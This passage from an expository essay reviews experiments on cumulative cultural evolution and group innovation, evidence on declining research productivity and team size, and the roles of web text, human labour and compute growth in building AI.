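Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, kept the task the same and varied the number of people, or "models", that a learner could copy. In their first experiment, beginners used image-editing software to reproduce a picture. Skill improved over ten generations when learners could see the work of five people from the previous generation, but not when they could see only one person's work. The second experiment started with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when each learner had only one model. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five models was more skilled than anyone with one.

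These results fit Henrich's model. The knot-tying experiment is especially relevant to Tasmania and the Polar Inuit, because it began with a skill that people could lose.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) found that more models had the opposite effect. The researchers asked 543 students to fold paper planes. Each student had five minutes to build a plane and three throws from a chair, and the longest throw counted. The next generation then studied the planes, with their distances written beside them, for a minute and a half each. In a comparison condition, each person built eight planes in turn and studied only their own previous one.

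| Planes studied before building | Number of chains | Change in flight distance, first to eighth generation |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's own | 31 | +1.38 metres |
| One other person's | 16 | +1.21 metres |
| Two people's | 8 | +0.22 metres |
| Four people's | 8 | −0.23 metres |

Larger populations produced more varied planes, and their best first-generation plane flew further. Learners still tended to copy the better planes, but they copied less accurately when they had seen more planes. Fay and colleagues suggest that four planes, four distances and four methods of folding were too much to remember. The planes in the larger populations also had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy.

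Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, object that the plane experiment was not a fair test of Henrich's model, because learners could not choose whom to study. They had to spend as much time on the worst performer as on the best, whereas people in the image-editing and knot experiments could see the scores and spend their time on the best. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, by four research groups, that support an effect of group size, and two that do not.

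The objection explains the conflicting results, but the plane experiment is still relevant. In Henrich's terms, a larger population improves the best available example but can also increase α, the amount a typical learner loses in copying. Which effect is larger depends on how easily people can ignore bad examples. A published ranking or a good teacher makes this easy, but it is harder for someone with a thousand unsorted manuals, whose position is closer to that of Fay's students.

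### One person with the whole group's time

Many of these experiments compare a group with an individual who has much less total working time. Derex, Edmiston and their co-authors gave both the same amount. They had 570 people play the totem game in one of four ways:

- chains of four people, with 25 minutes each
- groups of two or four people, working together for 25 minutes
- individuals working for a single session of 50 minutes
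- individuals working for four sessions of 25 minutes on separate days

The individuals who came back for four sessions did best. After 100 minutes of total work, they scored about 285 points higher than the chains, on a scale where the best average scores were in the hundreds. Chains and groups of four did about equally well.

Newcomers to a chain inherited a record of how to make every tool found so far, but they had to remake the tools before they could use them. By the fourth generation, this took 8.7 of their 25 minutes. The returning individuals had more tools to remake but needed only 3.2 minutes because they had practised. People in groups also duplicated one another's efforts. In groups of two, 45 per cent of the combinations a player tried were new to the group, compared with 34 per cent in groups of four. Individuals who worked for 50 minutes without a break tried fewer combinations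 in the second half.

An hour of group labour therefore achieves less than an hour of one experienced person's labour, at least in this game. But a group of four finishes in 25 minutes, while the individual needs four days. A chain can also continue after its first members have left, whereas no individual can practise for a thousand years. The individuals in this experiment had a complete written record of their discoveries, so they were not unaided humans as the baseline defines them.

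The time spent remaking tools may matter more in the long run. If each generation needs longer to learn what is already known, it has less time to add to it. Teaching can shorten the time needed to learn. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Robert Boyd found that players could easily reproduce a tool when they saw how a teammate had made it. Players who saw only the finished tool had to work out the missing steps.

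### Why partly connected groups won

Henrich and Muthukrishna's example of early electric cars suggested that too much contact can make everyone settle on one solution too soon. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested this with 144 students, who played a game about finding a medicine for a virus. Migliano and colleagues later simulated a similar game on the contact networks of the Agta.

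1. Every player starts with the same six ingredients and mixes three at a time. Repeats are allowed, so there are 56 possible mixtures. Unknown to the players, the ingredients belong to two families. The best mixture within a family scores 48 points, and the best mixture across families scores 28.
2. The best mixture in one family unlocks a new ingredient, A1. The best in the other unlocks B1. Nearly any medicine made with either one beats everything made from the original six.
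3. A1 leads to A2 and then to A3. B1 leads to B2 and B3 in the same way.
4. Neither line goes any further alone. To make a fourth-level discovery, a player has to combine A3 with B3, and the result scores far more than anything on a single line.

The researchers put the students into 24 groups of six. In 12 groups, everyone saw the other five members' work after each of the 72 rounds. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 rounds people saw only their partner's work. After that, one person at a time visited another pair for three rounds and then returned to their own pair for three, until each of the six had made one visit.

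| Discovery | Fully connected groups (of 12) | Partly connected groups (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 | 11 |
| B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Both A3 and B3 | 0 | 7 |
| A fourth-level ingredient | 0 | 7 |

The fully connected groups got stuck on one line, as in Migliano's simulation. Players usually adopted a new ingredient within two rounds of its discovery, and going back to explore the other line would then have lost them points, and therefore pay, on almost every attempt. On average, fully connected groups had made their best medicine by round 35.

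The pairs also tended to copy success, but they could not see each other's successes. Some therefore developed line A while others developed line B, and the visitors later brought the two together. All seven groups that had both third-level ingredients combined them. If the type of connection had made no difference, a split as uneven as seven groups to none would occur only about once in 200 experiments.

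Partial separation failed in five of the 12 groups. In three of these, all the pairs happened to follow the same line, which is the number of groups expected if each pair had chosen its line by tossing a coin. In the other two, the pairs started on different lines, but everybody learned from the first visits that one line was ahead and switched to it. Separation also hurt performance at first, and the fully connected groups would have won if the game had stopped halfway.

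The game also favoured separation because players could not lose a discovery once they had made it. Outside the laboratory, a small isolated group might forget line B before any visitor arrived. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) simulated both the loss of discoveries and the lack of variety, and found that an intermediate amount of separation worked best. Undivided populations kept complicated techniques but produced too little variety, while very fragmented ones could not keep the varied techniques they found.

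### When more connections help

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding location. The map had several peaks, so a group could settle on a lower one. Groups still did better in networks that spread information quickly than in those that spread it slowly.

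Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the structure of the two tasks. On the map, any player could move to any point at any time, so one lucky guess could reveal the highest peak to a group that had settled on a lower one. In the medicine game, the best solutions were not available to a player until the group had made a series of earlier discoveries, which no single guess could replace.

Real inventors face both kinds of problem. Choosing the best temperature for a furnace is like searching the map, because an engineer can try any setting right away. Building an aircraft required both a light engine and a controllable wing, each with its own long history. Fast communication helps with the first kind of problem, but with the second it may help most after separate groups have had time to develop the parts.

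### Sending each discovery to the right person

All these experiments change who can see whom, but none selects what people see based on what they already know. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) simulated groups with this kind of selection. Ten artificial players took part in a version of the game *Little Alchemy*, in which players combine elements to make new ones. For example, water and fire make steam, which can then be used in other combinations. The full game has 720 elements, and players start with four. A set of rules determined which past attempts each player heard about, up to 20 per turn.

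The researchers started with five standard arrangements, including no sharing, fixed pairs, a random network, and pairs with occasional visits, as in Derex and Boyd's experiment. They then had a language model write new sets of rules as short computer programs, tested each in 30 simulated games, and had the model revise the more successful ones. They repeated this search five times. After 150 turns, the best rules from each search led to 33 per cent more discoveries on average than the best standard arrangement, and the most successful rules overall led to 37 per cent more.

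To find out why, Colas and colleagues kept the sender, recipient and timing of each exchange but chose the contents at random. Discoveries by groups using the best rules then fell from 88 to 67, about as many as groups that shared nothing made. The number of messages did not predict success either. Good rules tended to spread recent discoveries, especially to players who already had the ingredients to use them. Some sent players warnings about combinations that had already failed. Others divided the players into specialist teams and mixed the teams later, much as the visits did in the medicine game.

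The rules also worked in conditions they had not been optimised for. The advantage was 17 per cent with six players and 49 per cent with 20, which suggests that choosing what to share matters more as a group grows. The advantage was 16 per cent when the players were language models.

The design of the game probably enlarged these gains. A player could use a shared element for only one turn, and added it permanently only by making it, so a message was worth little unless the recipient could act on it right away. The artificial players also began with a good idea of which elements would be useful later. The program that chose the messages had access to everything that every player knew, which no manager or journal editor has. Colas and colleagues have not yet tested the rules on groups of people. Their simulations still show how adding connections could bring no benefit while using the same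 connections better brings a large one.

### A wheel that improved without being understood

Groups may also improve a technique that none of their members can explain. In a 2019 experiment in Lille, Derex and three colleagues asked 140 students to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible settings. The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two settings and their speeds.

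In the basic version, the average speed rose from 124 metres an hour at the end of the first person's turn to 146 at the end of the fifth person's. The maximum was about 154. Each student then answered ten questions about which of two wheels would roll faster. The first person in a chain got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, compared with 3.3 for guessing.

In a second version, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but the wheels improved no faster. Most theories were incomplete or wrong. Only six of the 56 students who inherited one received a theory that covered both factors that mattered, which were the weights' distance from the hub and their balance around it. Students whose inherited theory covered only one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, partly because they stopped trying settings that would have revealed the other factor's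 effect.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Speeds rose again, but the quality of the written theories also rose over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. Scores on the ten questions were unrelated to speed. Högberg and colleagues argue that the questions tested the wrong skill, since people had practised building wheels, not comparing them. An earlier replication in Lyon had also found that technical reasoning was important.

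The Gothenburg correlation does not prove that better theories made the wheels faster, because later generations had both better settings to copy and more theories to read. But it weakens the claim that understanding did not improve. Even in Lille, students had hunches about balance that kept them from trying many bad settings. The experiments support a modest version of the claim about the Sumerian scribe, which is that people can improve a system beyond what they can explain if they get quick, accurate feedback and keep what works. When results take years to appear, wrong guesses waste more time, so a good theory is more useful.

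### Do groups have a general intelligence?

Each of the experiments above tested groups on one kind of task. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), the psychologist Anita Woolley and four colleagues looked for a general ability in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, varied tasks, including solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources.

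People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer from this that individuals have a general intelligence. A statistical method called factor analysis measures how much of the variation in scores a single underlying factor could explain. In Woolley's first study, one factor explained 43 per cent of the variation between groups, similar to the figure for individual intelligence tests. Groups that scored high on this factor also did better on a later task, playing draughts against a computer.

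This score was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence among a group's members. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when no one dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the test of reading emotions.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged these findings in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and that neither taking turns nor the number of women had the predicted effect. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several studies and argued that the evidence for a single factor was weak. They pointed out that if a few groups make little effort on any task, their low scores across all the tasks can make it look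 as if there is a general ability.

In 2021, Woolley and other researchers, led by Christoph Riedl, responded with a much larger analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. Several of these researchers had developed the original theory, so agreement from independent teams would carry more weight. The evidence now looks stronger for some general factor than for the claim that individual intelligence hardly matters.

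Even if the factor were well established, it would show only that some groups are better than others at many things. It would not show that a group is more intelligent than its best member, or that its ability grows as it adds people. Groups of two to five people are also far smaller than the research fields and corporations in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

### An hour compared with centuries

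Random assignment gives these experiments an advantage over any comparison of islands, but the experimenters fixed in advance what players could find. The medicine game had 16 ingredients to discover, and the wheel had a top speed. Because the experimenters also decided how hard each discovery would be, such tasks cannot show whether invention can continue indefinitely or whether ideas become harder to find.

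The tasks also determined which kind of group would have an advantage. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* argues more generally that conclusions about what accumulation requires depend partly on the task. In one experiment it discusses, people learned to tie knots from the finished knot, pictures of the steps, or a skilled partner. The partner helped with the most complicated knots but made no difference with the simpler ones. An experimenter who had used only simple knots could have concluded that teaching did not help.

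Players also learn their score within seconds and know that a higher score is better. Inventors often have to decide what counts as an improvement, and then wait to see whether they have made one. Parsons's first steam turbine performed worse than the piston engine, so a player judging by the latest score would have dropped it.

Most participants were university students, who already had years of schooling, could read and write, and knew some physics. Högberg and colleagues note that Stone Age toolmakers learned by handling real materials from childhood, and that their survival depended on the results. Students take part for a small payment, course credit or a cinema ticket. In Gothenburg, the theories got worse in the fifth generation, probably because those students knew nobody would read what they wrote.

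Finally, the groups were too small to test the population sizes in the historical argument. With the values used earlier for Henrich's model, a skill needs a few hundred learners to survive, while the largest group in the arrowhead experiment had 16 people. Groups of 8 and 16 did equally well, which could mean that the benefits of size level off at a small group size, or equally that an arrowhead drawn in a computer game leaves little room for improvement.

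## Records of modern research and large collaborations

Since the Second World War, governments and companies have hired many times more researchers than before, who shared results first by post and then almost instantly. Nobody assigned these researchers to large or small groups at random, so causes are harder to separate than in a laboratory experiment. But the records cover whole industries over several decades.

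### Growth per researcher

The eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research that Thorstad cites comes from four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which appeared in its final form in 2020. They start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If it stayed constant, as many models of economic growth assume, a fixed number of researchers could improve a technology by the same percentage every year.

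Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the average income of American men with a university degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. Less talented recruits earn less, so they count for less. The spending also includes equipment and materials.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

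1. Doubling every two years means continuous growth of about 35 per cent a year. They assume that this rate held steady from 1971 to 2014.
2. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers at chip companies and their equipment suppliers rose by a factor of 18.
3. The same growth from 18 times as many researchers means that each achieved one-eighteenth as much. Productivity fell by an average of 6.8 per cent a year, or by half about every ten years.
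4. At the productivity of 2014, a workforce the size of the one in 1971 would have managed growth of only 1.9 per cent a year (35 ÷ 18). One doubling would have taken it 36 years.

The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is counted. It drops to 8 if each company's research is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and rises to 26 under a broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

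Bloom and colleagues got a similar result for farming when they compared growth in maize, soybean, cotton and wheat yields with spending on breeding, bioengineering and crop protection. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year, which halves it every 14 years. They found a similar rate of decline in research that reduces deaths from cancer and heart disease.

These figures contradict Kremer's simple model, in which 18 times as many potential inventors would make technology grow 18 times as fast. In the chip industry, the extra people only kept growth from slowing down.

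### Objections to the measure

The measure counts equal percentage gains as equal amounts of new ideas, so going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts the same as going from two billion to four billion. If it counted each added transistor equally instead, researchers' productivity would have risen enormously. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that this is a matter of definition, and that a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their results show that a fixed number of researchers could not have sustained exponential growth, but they do not show that researchers have become worse at discovery.

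Another objection is that every product line might run into diminishing returns while new lines keep the whole economy growing, as when electricity took over from steam. Bloom and colleagues tested this on the entire US economy. Research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, but productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. This answers the objection only roughly, because an economy's growth also depends on how well it allocates workers and capital.

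The large rise in spending may itself explain much of the decline. Allowing for duplicated work, with λ at 0.75 as before, reduces the increase in useful effort from eighteenfold to about ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Transistor counts doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so although chip research got harder quickly in calendar time, each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

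### The burden of knowledge

In "The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'" (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones proposed one reason why research gets harder. He argued that accumulated knowledge helps researchers but also takes time to learn, so as it grows, each new generation has to study for longer or specialise more narrowly. Narrow specialists then need teammates who know the rest.

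Jones found in US patent records that inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, the average team grew by about 17 per cent per decade, and inventors became less likely to move between fields. In separate work, he found that Nobel laureates and other great innovators made their major achievements about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning.

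Newcomers in the totem-pole experiment faced the same problem on a small scale. They had to remake old tools before they could add new ones.

Other causes may have contributed to these trends. Competition for jobs can lengthen training, and email makes large teams easier to run. Better explanations also reduce the burden, since students now learn in a year the calculus that its inventors took decades to work out. But the three patterns together fit Jones's account well, and they suggest that as culture accumulates, the burden grows for learners whose lifespans and reading speeds hardly change.

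### What large teams do well

In 2007, Jones, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Teams also increasingly produced the most influential work. By the end of the period, a team's paper in these fields was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations. This advantage remained when the researchers excluded self-citations, which teams can make more often.

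Citations measure how much attention a paper gets. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans used a "disruption" score to study instead how far a paper changes the direction of its field. The score sorts later papers into three groups: A papers cite the new work but none of its sources, B papers cite both, and C papers cite only the sources.

disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

If A is 8, B is 2 and C is 10, the score is 0.3. A score near 1 means later researchers treated the work as a fresh start, while a score near −1 means they treated it as an addition to earlier work.

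In a collection of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, work by small teams tended to score higher for disruption. The typical paper's disruption ranking fell by 70 percentiles as the number of authors rose from 1 to 50. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write one of the most disruptive papers. The same people also tended to score lower when they worked in larger teams, so differences between individuals do not explain the whole pattern.

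The type of problem may explain more of it. The LIGO observatory, for example, needed about a thousand people to detect the gravitational waves that Einstein had predicted almost alone. Large teams often form when researchers already know what they want to build or test, and a small team could not have done this work.

### Disputes over declining disruptiveness

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied a similar score to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010, and the average for patents fell similarly from 1980. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so their share shrank as the total grew. Park and his colleagues linked the decline partly to researchers' use of a narrower range of earlier knowledge, which would fit the burden of knowledge.

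In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues challenged this result. They pointed out that a paper with no recorded sources automatically scores 1 if anyone cites it, because no later paper can cite its sources. Such records are often database errors, and they are more common among older papers. When Holst's team removed them, the decline largely disappeared. Park and his colleagues replied that the decline persists after they exclude these records or adjust for them.

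Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised a different problem, that papers now have much longer reference lists. A paper with 40 sources gives later authors more chances to cite one of them than a paper with 10. This raises B and C and pushes the score towards zero, even if the paper is equally original. Petersen's team has extended the criticism to comparisons of small and large teams.

The average decline is therefore weak evidence that science has become less inventive. The case for declining productivity in the chip industry is stronger because it depends on chip performance and research spending, not on citation habits.

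### Eighteen times as many artificial researchers

Genewein and colleagues accept that AI research will probably get harder too, but point out that a workforce of machines could grow much faster than a human one. Training more people takes years. If an AI system could do research as well as a person, its owner could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, running 18 times as many artificial researchers would cost no more than the original number after about 15 months. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its number of researchers 18-fold.

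Copying also avoids much of the burden of knowledge. Every human researcher has to learn a field from the beginning, whereas a developer can train one model and copy everything it has learned.

Between 1971 and 2014, chip research needed 18 times the effort, but the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold. If thinking had been the only input, and machines could have done it, the supply of thinking could have grown far faster than the effort required. This is a strong reply to an argument that rests only on falling research productivity.

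Genewein and colleagues limit the argument to the cognitive part of research, because artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data. The 18-fold figure includes spending on equipment and materials, which more copies of a program cannot replace. A chip designer, for example, has to wait for a factory to make the chip.

Better researchers might need fewer experiments, but they still have to choose which ones to run. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends choosing according to how plausible an idea is, what the test costs and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. That choice becomes more important as ideas become easier to produce.

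### More ideas than tests

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain as part of a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Nearly half used some form of AI every day. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), those who reported a net time saving put it at just under seven hours a week on average and spent most of it on more research.

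About 44 per cent of the scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41 per cent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 per cent had a smaller one. Among those who saved time with AI, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter.

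These are scientists' own estimates. The journalist Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that recruiting the scientists through online panels may have attracted unusually frequent users of AI. A larger backlog is not necessarily a sign of failure, since a scientist with more good ideas can choose better ones to test.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the company gave 400 social scientists free access to Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. After six months, they had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. The access lasted only two months, and social scientists often take years to finish a paper, so more papers may yet follow.

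The effect probably depends on how easily a field can check its results. Codreanu told Hall that a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. The biomedical data scientist James Zou added that automated laboratories can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

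Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and uses an economic model to explore how much AI could speed up discovery. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a speedup of about 2 times in computational fields with current AI and up to 16 times in the most optimistic scenario, with smaller gains in biology and chemistry because of laboratory work. The 16-times figure assumes that AI automates every non-physical step, so it is not a forecast.

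AI may also change which questions scientists ask. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that scientists who use AI have more individual influence but collectively study a narrower range of topics. Most of the AI in their data predates today's research agents. Still, the pattern resembles the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's medicine game, where everyone followed the first success instead of developing the alternative.

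### An encyclopedia, some proofs and a chess game

Most research teams are small compared with the crowds that can work together online. Three well-known collaborations pooled the knowledge of many volunteers, but they divided their tasks in very different ways.

Wikipedia, which began in 2001, had the easiest task to divide. Someone can write about a river without waiting for an article about a composer, and a reader who spots a wrong date can correct it in a minute. Its predecessor, Nupedia, put every article through a long expert review and completed only about two dozen in three years. Wikipedia had roughly 20,000 articles after its first year. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to compare 42 science articles with their counterparts in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found about four errors or omissions per article in Wikipedia and about three in *Britannica*, though *Britannica*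 disputed the method.

Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut found in 2008 that adding editors to a Wikipedia article raised its quality only if they coordinated well, and lowered it if they did not. When an article had many editors, it helped to have a small group do most of the work, but more discussion did not help. Writing an article is harder to divide among people than listing facts, because an article needs a consistent structure. Wikipedia bans original research, so its success shows that a crowd can collect and organise knowledge but is not evidence that a crowd can discover something new.

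The Polymath projects attempted mathematical discovery through open online collaboration. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help him find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that in a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses, a player can't fill more than a tiny fraction of the squares without completing a line. Within about six weeks, 27 people had written some 800 comments and had the main ideas of a proof. Gowers wrote that the process was to normal research "as driving is to pushing a car".

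A later project concerned gaps between prime numbers. In 2013 Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. His bound depended on a chain of separate calculations, so volunteers could each improve one and see at once how much the bound fell. Within a few months they had reduced it to 4,680. James Maynard then reduced it to 600 with a different method, which the group used to reach 246. The group was very good at improving known methods, but the two largest conceptual advances came from Zhang and Maynard, who each worked alone.

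Other Polymath projects stalled. One tried to solve the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about patterns in sequences of +1 and −1, and stopped without a proof. Terence Tao solved it in 2015, using a simplification from the project and a recent theorem by two other mathematicians. The group's work was useful, but its many participants had not found every idea the proof needed.

Chess was the hardest of the three to divide. In 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The World had a day for each move. Four young experts recommended moves, members discussed them in an online forum, and everyone could vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

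Many people can share the work of analysis by exploring different continuations, but choosing a move is harder to divide because the team can play only one, and it has to fit the plan behind the others. Votes from people who had not followed the analysis added little. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old expert on the team, helped it choose by turning the forum's best analysis into recommendations, which the voters usually followed. When her advice for move 58 appeared late, they chose a different move and soon lost.

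An earlier game suggests how much this organisation mattered. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov beat the World in 32 moves, when its members had only ten minutes for each move and no forum for discussion. The two games differed in the time allowed and in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of discussion. Kasparov's 50,000 opponents probably played better together than any of them would have alone, but they still lost to him.

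## Compute, people and shared text in the making of AI

Most of the people who helped to make today's AI did not know that they were working together, unlike the Polymath mathematicians and Kasparov's opponents. They wrote encyclopedia articles, answered strangers' programming questions and argued about films, and companies later trained language models on that text. Modern AI therefore draws on the same three inputs as earlier technology: people, the connections that gathered their work, and compute.

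### How the web became training material

A language model learns by predicting text, which developers divide into tokens (words or pieces of words). During training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a passage. A program compares these with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The parameters can come to encode anything that regularly improves the predictions, such as grammar, facts or the usual steps of an argument.

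This method needs an enormous amount of text that machines can copy easily, and nobody had such a collection before the web. Since 2008 the non-profit Common Crawl has gathered billions of web pages for anyone to download. Developers also used web users' choices to select text. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had a score of at least three. When it trained GPT-3 a year later, it went through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of its much larger sample of Common Crawl. As in Colas and colleagues' simulations, selecting what to pass on mattered as well as the amount.

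In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute, without sleeping, would take about 80,000 years. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, about a hundred-thousandth of that number. Children also learn from seeing, touching and being corrected, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much better ways of learning from text may exist.

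AI models now add to the record they learn from. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) describe a model as both an instrument for studying a culture and a new actor that changes it. They cite research that used patterns in published papers to predict which discoveries independent scientists would make at nearly the same time. This supports Henrich and Muthukrishna's view that most inventions recombine ideas already in circulation. Guilbeault and colleagues expect such forecasts to become less accurate as models produce more of the culture.

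Replacing human text with machine-written text could also damage the shared record. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that rare material disappeared first, much as rare skills do in a small population. Other researchers largely avoided the problem by keeping the original human text and adding the machine-written text to it.

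### Researchers, labellers and chipmakers

The breakthrough that began the current period of AI combined pictures from the web, human labour and computing power. Around 2009, researchers started building ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million web pictures. Through an online marketplace, they paid about 49,000 people in 167 countries to label them. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network, in the annual ImageNet contest. It got 15 per cent of the pictures wrong, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. The network's basic design dated from the 1980s, and the team trained it on two graphics chips that Nvidia had made for video games.

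A little human work can also substitute for a lot of compute. In 2022 OpenAI had about 40 contractors write good answers to users' requests and rank the answers its models gave. People preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these answers and rankings to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, while Google's 2023 paper on its Gemini models lists more than a thousand authors. This fits Wu, Wang and Evans's finding that small teams more often changed a field's direction and large teams more often developed it. The hardware depends on an even wider network of people. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from many suppliers. Nobody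 could design such a machine alone, which makes it a clear example of cumulative culture.

### The calculation behind tenfold growth

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year by multiplying three factors.

| Factor | Growth per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.5 times | Calculation that one dollar buys |
| Investment | 2.5 times | Dollars spent on computing hardware |
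| Algorithms | 3 times | Reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance |

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, which is close to the observed growth in the largest training runs, about fourfold a year over the past decade. The third factor comes from better methods. If a new method reaches the same score with a third of the compute, the chips a company already has can do what used to take three times as many.

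The hardware factor is the most certain, because its trend goes back six decades. Investment depends on whether companies can keep finding the money. Estimates for algorithms vary most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 a year. For recent models, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of 6 a year. With all three factors combined, effective compute would grow by a factor of 6.4 a year using the lower estimate and 22.5 using the higher. Over a decade, it would multiply by about 100 million or about 30 trillion, respectively.

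Recent chip sales suggest slower growth in the first two factors. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson, finds that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute would then grow 7.5-fold a year.

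Counting arithmetic operations can also understate what the chips do. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. How fast a model runs often depends on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, the same bottleneck that slowed LineShine on its second test.

### What scaling laws predict

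More compute is useful to AI developers because they can predict some of what it will buy. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to the resources used in training. In its simplest form:

error = E + k × C^(−α)

C is the training compute. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict another person's next word perfectly. The constants k and α come from experiments, and α determines how quickly the avoidable part of the error shrinks.

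Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093. At that value, ten times the compute removes only 19 per cent of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times the compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each halving takes a little over three years. Such results can therefore form a straight line on a graph even though the compute needed rises very steeply.

Within a limited range, the forecasts have been very accurate. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted its final error from models that had used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Developers can therefore test a design cheaply on a small model before committing to an expensive run, provided the design behaves the same way at both sizes.

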